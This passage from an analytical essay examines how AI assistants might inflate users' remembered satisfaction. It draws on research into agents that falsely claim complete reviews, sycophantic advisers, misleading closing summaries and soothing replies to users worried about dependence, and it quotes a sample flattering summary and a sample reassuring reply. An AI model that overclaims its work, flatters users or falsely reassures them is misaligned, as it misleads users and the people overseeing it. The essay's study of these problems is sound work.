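A warm goodbye does improve one moment, so it deserves some effect on the rating. Suppose a session of T minutes has an average pleasantness of m, and the assistant adds t minutes at pleasantness g. The average then rises by

(g − m) × t / (T + t)

In the spreadsheet session, adding a one-minute goodbye at 4 to 50 minutes at 2.4 raises the average by 0.03 points, as shown in the earlier table. After only four minutes at 2.4, the same goodbye would have raised the average by 0.32. The peak-end rule predicts a one-point rise in both cases if the session would otherwise have ended at 2, so the gap between the predicted rise and the rise in the average is greatest in long sessions.

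How much of a rise in V is inflation also depends on the purpose of the session. Someone who talks to an assistant for company largely wants the pleasant feeling, and a kind farewell is part of that. The budget user wanted correct figures, and a kind farewell doesn't make them more accurate, so nearly all of any rise in V from the farewell is inflation.

What happens in the week after the session may weaken the effect of its ending. The paper on Chinese medicine cites research in which peaks and endings became less predictive somewhere between three and seven weeks after an experience, so a survey after one week would still pick up their effect. But the user has since opened the budget and found a wrong savings figure, and may now think of the episode as ending with that discovery instead of the goodbye. For a file that people keep using, the 0.2 points estimated earlier are probably closer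 to the most a goodbye could add than to what it usually adds. A goodbye could matter more in a survey that appears as soon as the conversation closes.

### A better last ten minutes

Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that doctors be especially gentle at the end of a painful procedure, because patients who remember less pain may be more willing to return for an examination that could save their lives. The researchers acknowledge a tension between using faulty memory and respecting patients' autonomy. An assistant has a weaker excuse for improving the user's memory of a session, because coming back is good for the user only if the help is good.

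The assistant can still end the session well by using the remaining time to do something useful. Once the total is correct, it could immediately point out that the insurance row and the savings column also look wrong. This is less pleasant than stopping there, but it leaves ten minutes to work on them. If the assistant then fixes the insurance row too, the user has a good reason to remember the ending fondly. A short, friendly goodbye does no harm, provided it lets the user leave when they want to.

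## Can a closing summary make a session seem to have achieved more than it did?

An assistant often ends a session by summarizing what was achieved. A friendly tone may improve the user's mood, but the content can also change what they believe the session did for them. The assistant might overstate the result, make the starting point look worse than it was, or credit the user with insight or skill. If a survey about a 50-minute session arrives a week later, the user may find the short summary easier to recall than the session itself.

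### Two summaries of one session

At the end of the spreadsheet session, the assistant could write this:

> Your grand total now includes the last two rows, which it had left out. The yearly insurance premium still appears in every month, and the savings column still uses income from the wrong month, so this file isn't reliable for planning your savings yet. I haven't checked the other formulas.

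Or it could write this:

> When we started, the grand total your whole budget leads up to was wrong, and a mistake like that can upset a household's plans for months. We traced the error to its source, and the total now counts every row. The repair kept the layout you built, and seeing it through took real patience. No template could match how well you know your own money. I hope you enjoy planning with a total that adds up!

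The second summary contains no false sentences, although a few are opinions that nobody could check. It opens with the most alarming fact about the old file. It then describes the one successful repair but omits the two remaining faults, so a user who believes the last line will start planning with a wrong savings figure. Between the opening and the last line, the assistant also praises the user's patience and knowledge, which makes the session feel like a shared success.

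The value a user remembers (V in the endorsement formula) depends partly on how much they think things improved, so an assistant can raise it by making the starting point seem worse or the result seem better. Suppose the file deserved 4 out of 10 before the session and 6 after it, a gain of 2. If the user remembers a 3 before and a 7 after, the remembered gain is 4, twice the real one, even though each memory is off by only one point.

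In 2017, Todd Rogers and colleagues studied the use of true but misleading statements in negotiations, which they called paltering. Negotiators who paltered tended to defend themselves by saying they had told the truth, while the people they misled cared about the false impression. Paltering helped negotiators get better deals but put their reputations at risk. An assistant could produce the second summary without planning to mislead anyone, just by habitually mentioning successes and leaving out the rest.

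Outright false statements can also change what people remember. In 1978, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a traffic accident and then asked a question that mentioned the wrong road sign. Many later remembered the wrong sign. The question had a stronger effect just before the memory test than right after the slides, which suggests that a summary sent with the survey would affect answers more than the same summary at the end of the session. But a road sign is easy to miss, and a user who has spent 50 minutes on a spreadsheet should be harder to mislead about what happened to it.

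### Remembering a worse start

Even without a summary, people can remember their starting point as worse than it seemed at the time. In 1984, Michael Conway and Michael Ross reported a study of students who wanted to take a study skills course. The students rated their own skills, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a three-week course or a waiting list. Afterwards, everyone tried to recall their first ratings. The students on the waiting list made no consistent error, but those who had taken the course remembered giving themselves lower ratings than they had.

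The course had no effect on grades, but the students who took it reported more improvement than the others and expected better results. Months later, they remembered their grades from that term as higher than they had been. Conway and Ross proposed that people rebuild the past from what they expect to have happened. Someone who assumes that a course works, but sees no great skill in themselves now, can keep believing in it by deciding that they used to be worse.

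Effort justification may have contributed, since the course took three weeks. But nobody had told these students that their old skills were poor. An assistant that emphasizes in its closing summary how bad things were at the start would be suggesting the revised memory directly, which could plausibly have a larger effect. No published experiment appears to have tested this with an assistant.

Surgery patients also report more improvement when they look back. *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* measured improvement after hernia repair and gallbladder removal in two ways. The conventional method asks about symptoms before and after the operation and takes the difference. The retrospective method relies on patients' memory of their symptoms before the operation, and it gave larger improvements.

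The larger figure is sometimes the right one. In 1979, George Howard and colleagues argued that training can change the standard people use to rate themselves. A user who thought they were good with formulas may discover during the session how little they knew, and their lower rating of their earlier skill would then be more accurate than the original. This objection applies less to Conway and Ross, who asked students to recall their original ratings rather than rate their old skills again.

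People may also find improvement where someone has told them to expect it. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested this in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991), using commercial tapes with hidden messages that supposedly improved memory or raised self-esteem. All 237 participants wanted these benefits. The researchers varied the labels independently of the contents, so some people who thought they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape.

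After a month, neither kind of tape produced the effect its makers claimed. Participants improved somewhat in both memory and self-esteem whichever tape they had used, which the researchers attributed to a general placebo effect. More than a third believed they had improved specifically in the area named on the label.

A closing summary, like such a label, names the benefit the user is supposed to have received. But participants saw the label before they started, so it could shape what they noticed over the next month, whereas a summary comes after the work is done. The tape experiment is therefore closer to an assistant that promises at the start to make the user "confident with budgets" and says at the end that it has.

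Both experiments concerned personal abilities, which are hard to observe. A user who saved a copy of the old spreadsheet can open it and check how bad it was. An assistant can exaggerate more easily when it describes the user's earlier state of mind, for example by writing, "You came in feeling lost, and now you understand your budget."

### What users can check

The budget user can check the repaired total with a calculator, but they can't check a claim like "This would have taken you three hours alone," because they didn't do the work alone. Even experts can badly misjudge how much time they saved.

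METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers in 2025. The developers chose 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% CI roughly 2% to 39%).

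The slowdown itself may be out of date, since the developers used tools from early 2025. In a second experiment, which METR began later that year and reported on in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR also considered them unreliable, because many developers didn't want to work without AI and held back tasks they might have had to do without it. It thought developers probably gained more from AI than a year earlier.

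The size of the misjudgment matters more than its direction for a user's later verdict on the assistant. These developers had just done the work themselves, yet their estimate of AI's effect was wrong by 39 percentage points. If an assistant had ended each session by saying it had saved them half an hour, few would have had grounds to dispute the claim.

Users could check many other claims but often don't. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) reviews several small studies of people supervising coding agents, AI programs that write and change software over many steps with little oversight. Four engineers in one study paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of what the assistant had produced. In interviews, 17 developers described spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews. In another project, an interface designed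 to help people find an agent's errors raised users' confidence more than their accuracy.

### How agents describe their own work

Coding agents keep a log of every file they open and every command they run, so researchers can compare an agent's report with what it did. A report overclaims if it describes more work, checking or success than took place.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, made this comparison for 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and four models whose weights are publicly available. They gave each model five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model attempted every task 20 times, except for one model that refused three of the tasks, making 1,140 runs in all. All the files for a task fitted within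 the amount of text each model could process at once. They also asked the models to report how they had scoped their review.

The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line unique to that file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs the report was misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or didn't mention the gap (27.5%). The rate of misleading reports in incomplete runs ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6.

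Smyth and colleagues had also planted one to four faults in the files for each task, which let them measure how much the unread files harmed the user.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

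The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most faults, so a candid report was no sign of better work. This is partly because admissions were more common in the proof-checking task, where the faults were harder to find. But a user who reads an admission knows that someone still has to check the remaining files. A false claim of completeness gives the user no reason to look again, even though the agent has missed more than half of the faults.

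These percentages don't describe agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also relied on another AI model to judge what the reports claimed. Studies of ordinary work give lower rates, but those rates can include only the false claims that researchers find.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 real coding sessions in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. The overall rate of objections fell over time, but the share that concerned misreporting grew. Their method can't detect overclaims that the developer believed, which are the ones most likely to raise a rating.

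Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined some of these episodes in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The others misreported an observation, credited work to the wrong place, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

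That percentage describes the kinds of false claims that users caught, not the share of reports that are false. To estimate that share, Yang and colleagues examined a separate random sample of 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them.

Many of the overstated claims accompanied real work. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, ran 225 tests successfully, sent the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done." The spreadsheet user faces much the same problem if the assistant says the budget is fixed. The assistant did repair the total, and because that is the easiest part to check, it makes the rest of the claim more believable.

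Agents' reports also leave out most of what the agents did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 coding sessions, 5,115 of which had both a report and a log to compare. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. When they gave another model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the kinds of actions the agent had taken, it recovered about a fifth of them.

The typical session contained 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Leaving things out is mostly unavoidable, because a report that listed all 59 actions would be useless to most readers. The low percentage therefore isn't evidence of deception, but the agent still has a great deal of freedom to choose which four things to mention.

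Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when an agent followed its plan, its report listed actions in the order it had done them, but the further it departed from the plan, the more the order in its report resembled the plan instead. In the spreadsheet session, an assistant that had promised to check the total, the insurance row and the savings column might later report checking all three, because a program that produces likely text can easily produce both the promise and a matching summary. The finding concerns the order of actions, though, and doesn't establish that the reports were false.

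These three studies of real sessions all used the same public collection, SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues started from the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement across three separate collections would be. All three also concern programmers, who are better equipped than most people to notice when a computer hasn't done what it reported.

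### When overclaiming would pay

None of these studies asked users later whether they were glad to have used the agent. The nearest evidence concerns users who caught a false claim. Yang and colleagues found that dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded work by the agent. A language model classified 40.28% of these users' messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably about the broken software, which would have annoyed users even if the agent had reported it accurately.

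A discovered overclaim thus probably lowers the user's opinion, and an undiscovered one may raise it. Let q be the share of overclaims that users discover before they answer the survey. If an undiscovered overclaim adds one point to the rating and a discovered one takes off two (both figures are invented), overclaiming raises the average rating when

(1 − q) × 1 > q × 2

which is true if q is below one third. The budget user works with the file all week, so they will probably find the wrong savings figure, and the overclaim is likely to backfire. A user who asked for a review of 60 contracts may never open the ones that the assistant skipped. On this reasoning, overclaiming pays best on long, tedious jobs, which people delegate because they don't want to look at the material themselves.

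### Error or training

Some false reports look like simple mistakes. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues added four files to a folder that held six and reported a total of 14. Others may repeat the mistakes of helper agents, which do parts of a job for the main agent. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 sometimes passes on a helper's claims without verifying them. When Smyth's team required six of the models to use helpers, the agents more often opened every file, but 83% to 100% of the reviews still left incomplete came with misleading reports.

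Training is the other likely cause. If the person or program that scores an agent's work sees only the final report, an agent that falsely claims to have read every file earns the same reward as one that read them all, with much less work. An agent that admits a gap could score lower than one that hides it. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its model o3 and tried to correct the problem by rewarding honest admissions of failure. With the later GPT-5.6 models, 93.6% of incomplete reviews still had misleading reports.

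Training could also produce false reports without rewarding them. On easy tasks, an agent that finishes the job and then reports success is always telling the truth. Training on such tasks never teaches it to distinguish finishing from saying it has finished, and the difference appears only when the work becomes long or difficult. Smyth and colleagues offer this as an alternative to the reward explanation, but they tested neither.

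Counting reports that understate the work could help show whether an agent loses track of what it did or has learned to look finished. An agent that loses track should sometimes forget a file it has read, while one that has learned to look finished should nearly always overstate its work. Researchers could get this count from the logs if they looked for errors in both directions, but not from user complaints, because people seldom object when an assistant has done more than it said. The cause makes little difference to a user's later verdict, however, because a mistaken "all fixed" raises V as much as a learned one.

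### Credit for the user

The second spreadsheet summary also praised the user. Such praise may raise V if it convinces users that they learned something or showed good judgment.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* tested how people respond to an assistant that flatters them throughout a conversation. The researchers used different instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, two were instructed to flatter gently or strongly, and the default version got no special instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to one version each. Each person discussed three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

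Participants were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the default (an average of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 compared with 4.26). In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions.

| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Satisfaction compared with the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|
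| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Gently flattering | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.52 |

The satisfaction figures are adjusted for other differences between participants. Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the default.

The default version may have left little room for improvement because it was already flattering. When a user told it they had written a piece of work, its feedback became more positive in 79.5% of the comparisons that showed a difference. The rate was about the same for the two flattering versions, but 64.4% for the accuracy-first version. If an assistant's usual summary already compliments the user, stronger compliments may therefore not raise its ratings, but removing the existing ones could lower them.

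The experiment can't show whether participants disliked the accuracy-first version because it disagreed more or because it was less warm. This matters for closing summaries because an assistant can report two unrepaired faults in a friendly way. People may also mind being contradicted about their politics more than being told that a savings column is wrong. Participants gave their ratings right after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would last a week.

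In a second experiment, 198 other people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions. All four groups improved their drafts slightly, and the quality of their final emails didn't differ significantly. Flattery therefore didn't measurably harm these short emails, but the task may have been too easy to reveal any harm. The stakes are higher when a user leaves a wrong figure in a budget because a summary made the job sound finished.

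### A summary that lists what failed

An honest summary, like the first one, tells the user what changed, what failed and what nobody has checked. If the assistant knows how it tested a repair, it should say so, because "I compared the total with the sum of all the rows" gives the user a check they can repeat.

Current models can write such summaries, though some do so far more often than others. Claude Opus 5 reported skipping files in 25 of the 61 review runs where it had done so, compared with 3 of 78 for the version of GPT-5.6 that misled most often. Developers can check a summary against the log before the user sees it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this claim by claim. In a test on real reports, it caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same underlying model caught only 60% when it was simply asked to look for such claims.

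A list of failures can mislead too. If the assistant puts a wrong savings figure ninth among a dozen minor warnings about fonts and column widths, most users won't read that far. The assistant should start with the problems that could change what the user does next, and it can leave out trivial ones.

The assistant can describe the starting point fairly by keeping a copy of the old file and stating what was wrong with it, without adding how worrying such errors can be. It can also give the user specific, true credit. If the user did spot the problem, the assistant can say, "You noticed that the total looked too low, and that led us to the missing rows," which shows them that their habit of checking is worth keeping.

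## Can an assistant convince users that their reliance on it is healthy?

A closing summary describes one session, but an assistant can also comment on the user's whole habit of using it. Suppose that six months after the spreadsheet session, the user asks the assistant about money most days, even before small purchases, and has stopped going through the budget with their partner on Sundays. When they ask whether they rely on the assistant too much, it replies that their use is perfectly healthy, which it has no way of knowing. If the user believes it, they may judge their reliance more generously in every later survey.

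### One remark, many ratings

Flattering summaries and warm goodbyes mostly raise V, the value the user remembers getting, while reassurance about reliance lowers S, the standard they judge by. An assistant can also lower S for a single session, as the false remark about the weekend would. But a belief about how much reliance is normal affects the user's answer to every later question about relying on the assistant, regardless of how they used it that month.

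Suppose a monthly survey asks, "Are you glad you rely on the assistant?" The user remembers getting a value of 3 in the first month, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, and would normally judge by a standard of 3. Now compare a glowing summary that raises V by one point in the first month with a reassuring remark that lowers S to 2 from then on. In the second month, the reassured user answers

E = 3 + (2 − 2) + 0 = 3

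instead of 2.

| Month | V | Rating with neither | Rating after a glowing summary in month 1 | Rating after reassurance in month 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

In this invented example, the summary adds one point over three months and the reassurance adds three. The user's old standard would probably return with time, but even if half the effect faded each month, the reassurance would still add 1.75 points.

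The user is also less likely to notice the error, because nothing in the spreadsheet shows how much a person should rely on software. This is a problem for any test based on considered approval, such as the one in Claude's constitution, because the assistant has influenced the standard users apply when they reflect.

### How an assistant can lower the standard

| What the assistant tells the user | How the standard falls |
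|---|---|
| "Everyone runs their budget past an assistant now." | The user compares their habit with other people's heavy use |
| "It's like using a calculator." | Skills the user no longer practises stop counting as a loss |
| "Think of me as a friend who's good with money." | Daily questions look like closeness instead of need |
| "There's still a silly stigma about using AI." | A worry about the habit becomes a worry about other people's opinions |
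| "The critics have mostly never tried it." | The partner's objections stop counting as evidence |
| "Asking this shows how self-aware you are." | The user takes having asked the question as a good answer to it |

Some of these remarks are partly fair. Few people are worse off for having forgotten long division, but a calculator doesn't advise anyone on whether to buy a sofa. A friend who is good with money can be busy, disagree or get tired of the subject, which limits how much anyone relies on them. Most users may do the same thing, but common habits, such as sleeping too little, can still be bad for people.

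The remarks about stigma and critics also affect how the user interprets later evidence. If their partner complains about the missed Sundays, the user can attribute the complaint to stigma rather than to their absence.

Nobody seems to have tested whether remarks like these raise later endorsement. A developer could randomly give users who ask about their reliance either a soothing or a neutral reply, then survey them a month later. But deliberately soothing people who may be dependent would be hard to justify, so the evidence may well stay indirect.

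### Two answers to a worried user

Users sometimes ask whether their reliance on a chatbot is healthy. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky et al., 2026) analysed 318 posts by teenagers about Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. In 8.5% of the posts, the writers questioned whether their use was normal, often hoping for reassurance. One asked whether it was healthy to rely on the bots "for missing parental guidance". These teenagers asked other people on Reddit, but a user can also ask the chatbot.

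When they do, a pleasing reply looks like an ordinary answer to an ordinary question. If users approve of it, training can make it more common in the same way as it would a clear explanation of a formula. The budget user might receive this reply:

> Not at all! Lots of people talk to me about money every day, and it's no different from using a calculator. Just asking shows how self-aware you are. Nobody should make you feel bad for getting support.

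Or they might receive this one:

> Possibly. You've asked me about money on most days this month, often about small purchases, but I can't see the rest of your life. Have you stopped doing anything since you started asking me? If you couldn't reach me for a week, which decisions would be hard?

The assistant could send the first reply to anyone, because nothing in it depends on this user. The second mentions what the assistant has observed and asks about what it doesn't know. When asked what they have stopped doing, the user may mention the Sundays with their partner, which the assistant could never have learned about from the number of messages.

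Heavy use alone doesn't distinguish reliance from dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that emotional reliance on an AI becomes overreliance when it grows increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. An assistant can help users tell the difference by asking plainly about most of these signs: whether they can stop, whether they still turn to anyone else, and whether they still make their own decisions.

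The second reply may well get a lower rating. In the policy discussions described earlier, people were less satisfied with an assistant instructed to put accuracy first, and a user who hoped to hear "not at all" might likewise be less satisfied with "possibly".

### Dependence in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of dependence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team had Claude models screen and rate the conversations. On a test set, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient criterion on a four-level scale.

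One measure in the study was "reliance and dependency", defined as users coming to need the assistant to function well in their daily lives. This is closer to dependence than to reliance, since people who use the assistant as one tool among many and manage normally without it are rated "none". Anthropic's summary of the study gives the approximate rates.

| Level | Signs in the conversation | Share of conversations |
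|---|---|---|
| Mild | Habitual checking or discomfort without the assistant, but the user still functions | 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | Difficulty functioning without it and distress when it is unavailable | 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | The user can't function without it | 1 in 2,500 |

These are shares of conversations, and the share of dependent users could be higher or lower, because Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation. Someone who consults the assistant 40 times a day in short, businesslike exchanges might never show any of these signs, and one dependent user could account for dozens of the conversations that show them.

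About 3,850 conversations reached the moderate or severe level. In one group of severe cases, users asked for guidance on decisions as basic as whether to shower or eat first. Many users dismissed other sources of help, such as therapy or family, as inadequate. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter had no other support, had lost touch with it or had rejected it, while most had some support and used the assistant to fill the gaps. If an assistant told these users that everyone relies on it this way, the claim might soothe them, but it would be false.

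### Approval and regret

Sharma and colleagues mainly studied conversations that could disempower users, meaning that a user might come away with false beliefs or hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. They expected several conditions, including dependence, to make users easier to mislead. Potentially disempowering conversations were more common where signs of dependence were stronger.

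The researchers also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Potentially disempowering conversations received a thumbs up more often than average, whether they involved false beliefs, moral judgments or personal decisions.

The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had happened. Conversations got below-average ratings when users had sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted sending it, or when they appeared to have adopted moral judgments that weren't their own. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings.

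The low ratings are less informative than they look because the researchers recognized many of these cases by the user's regret, and a person who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs up. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more relevant to whether an assistant can falsely reassure users about their reliance. Most of those people showed no regret, presumably because they hadn't discovered the mistake. A user who wrongly believes that their reliance is healthy hasn't discovered the mistake either.

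The ratings also call for caution because people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Users gave their ratings while the conversation was fresh, so the ratings don't measure what they would have said a month later. The sample also measures approval of potentially disempowering conversations in general, and reassurance about reliance would be a small part of those.

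Users' approval doesn't automatically carry over into training either. Companies often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that the preference model scored highest. This didn't change the share of disempowering replies much. The model's scores didn't reflect users' apparent preference for such replies, but they did little to discourage them.

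### Three weeks with a flattering adviser

A user's standard can also fall without the assistant saying anything about reliance. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to create a sycophantic adviser that supported users' views, a neutral one that took no side, and a challenging one that questioned their reasoning. In one experiment, 500 people described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with each adviser, without being told which was which. When asked which one they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic adviser, compared with the roughly 33% expected by chance.

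People who preferred the flattering assistant were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their preference therefore doesn't seem to rest on a mistaken belief that flattery is good advice, at least in a single sitting.

A longer experiment with 1,364 people tested the effects of repeated use. Some participants had 12 conversations over three weeks with one of the advisers, and a control group had none. Participants who used the sycophantic adviser found their conversations more helpful than participants who used the neutral one did, and felt better afterwards. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20), even though they spent about as much time with other people as before.

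Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being easily understood by an AI makes people expect more from friends and family. The neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by their adviser. In the sycophantic group, the difference was only 0.13 points.

If users judge the assistant against the people they could have asked instead, a lower opinion of those people lowers S. The drop of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale is equivalent to about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. If S fell by that much, the budget user's rating of the assistant would rise from 3 to 3.13. A survey about only the assistant would record this as an improvement, although part of it came from the user being less happy with everyone else.

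The effect is small, and the researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be replicated. They also chose topics where agreement was most likely to do harm, with the user considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Advice about formulas would probably affect users' friendships less.

### Attachment without better well-being

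Users may conclude that an assistant is good for them because they follow its advice or feel close to it. Two trials from 2025 give reasons to doubt this. In one, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau and colleagues had people in the UK discuss a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About three quarters later reported following its advice, but two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually with it.

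In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a model behaved as though it wanted a relationship with the user. Over a month, participants became attached to the relationship-seeking versions, with no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. They also came to see such an AI more as a friend than as a tool. An assistant may therefore not need to compare itself to a friend, because its manner can lead users to make the comparison themselves.

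These trials also don't show that relying on an assistant makes the average person unhappy. Well-being didn't improve, but it didn't clearly fall either, and Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found no difference in emotional well-being between users of their three advisers. A few people can be doing badly without it showing in the average, but there is as little basis for warning every user as for reassuring every user.

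Signs of overreliance are also much more common than visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations with characters on Character.AI and Replika, another companion service, which 110 adults had donated for research. They found at least one behaviour linked to overreliance in 72 conversations (63.2%) and observable harm to the user or their relationships in 12 (10.5%), so at least 60 of the 72 showed no visible harm. Some harm may not have appeared in the text, and people who donate their conversations may differ from other users.

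The most serious claims about harm come from lawsuits. Nguyen and colleagues describe *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline activities before dying by suicide. As described, her allegations concern his relationship with the chatbot as a whole rather than any reassurance about his reliance on it.

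### Teenagers who criticize their own use

Companion chatbots probably can't easily persuade people that heavy use is healthy, since heavy users do complain about it. In 18.9% of the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, teenagers called their own use excessive or unhealthy, and they were often frustrated that they couldn't stop. Others described losing sleep, falling behind at school or giving up drawing and writing. Some cut back after recognizing the harm or getting more involved in life offline.

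These percentages don't show how common such worries are, because the researchers searched for posts containing words like "addict" and "unhealthy", which people who feel fine about their use have no reason to write. But the posts do show that users can judge a chatbot harshly despite its charm. A falling grade, like a wrong savings figure, is hard to explain away. The budget user has less evidence about their reliance, since nobody grades them on whether they can still plan a month alone.

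The posts also undermine the compliment about self-awareness, because many of these teenagers understood their situation well and still went back. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found in a larger set of posts that knowing the companion was artificial didn't protect people from guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards it. A user who asks "Am I relying on you too much?" may be showing insight, but may equally have tried to cut down and failed.

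### Who needs a different answer?

Developers can make a chatbot less likely to encourage dependence. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers, using scenarios written by clinicians. By default, the chatbots failed the test for emotional dependence 54% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence, the failure rate fell to 15%.

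The improvement was less reliable when the simulated teenager turned down outside help. Failures on emotional dependence then increased for over 90% of the chatbots. A real teenager who refuses to talk to anyone else may most need a chatbot that doesn't encourage dependence. One language model played the teenagers and another judged the replies, so the exact rates may not carry over to real conversations.

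Most adult users probably don't need a warning. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite.

People who ask whether they rely on an assistant too much aren't a random sample, of course. Suppose that heavily attached users are 20 times as likely to ask as everyone else (an invented figure). Their share of those who ask would be

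(0.0015 × 20) / (0.0015 × 20 + 0.9985) ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. An assistant that told everyone who asked that they weren't too attached would be right 97% of the time. It would also be wrong every time a heavily attached user asked. A high average accuracy is therefore no defence of a standard soothing reply, because the reply is the same whether or not the person has a problem.

Among users who ask whether their reliance is healthy, the true share with a problem could be well above 3%, since emotional attachment is only one way to depend on an assistant. The budget user may feel no attachment to the assistant but no longer be able to plan a month's spending without it.

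### When users learn what an agent is after

People might hold a reassuring belief less firmly if they knew why the assistant had encouraged it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people towards risky decisions when they asked about managing their money. About half of them used an interface called DISARM, which, after the agent's third reply, displayed a warning and labelled manipulative messages by the kind of pressure they applied. Users could click on a message to see the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

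Participants rated their belief in a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those who saw DISARM's disclosures moved 78% less towards the agent's position than those who didn't. They also considered the advice more biased and less worth acting on, and the agent less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned.

Some of the approval depended on users not knowing what the AI was doing, as in the experiment with sponsored books. But Smith and colleagues showed people the warning, the tactics and the aim together, so we can't tell how much the aim mattered by itself. A prominent label reading "manipulative" might put people off good advice too.

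The disclosures were also unusually accurate, because DISARM could read the agent's plan for each message. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely matched theirs. An assistant that soothes users because training rewarded doing so may have no written plan to disclose.

An assistant could still mention its conflict of interest when discussing a user's reliance, for example by saying, "Companies often train assistants like me partly on users' approval, so ask someone who knows you as well." Smith and colleagues cite research in which disclosures backfired, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Suggesting that the user ask someone else may therefore help more than admitting the conflict.

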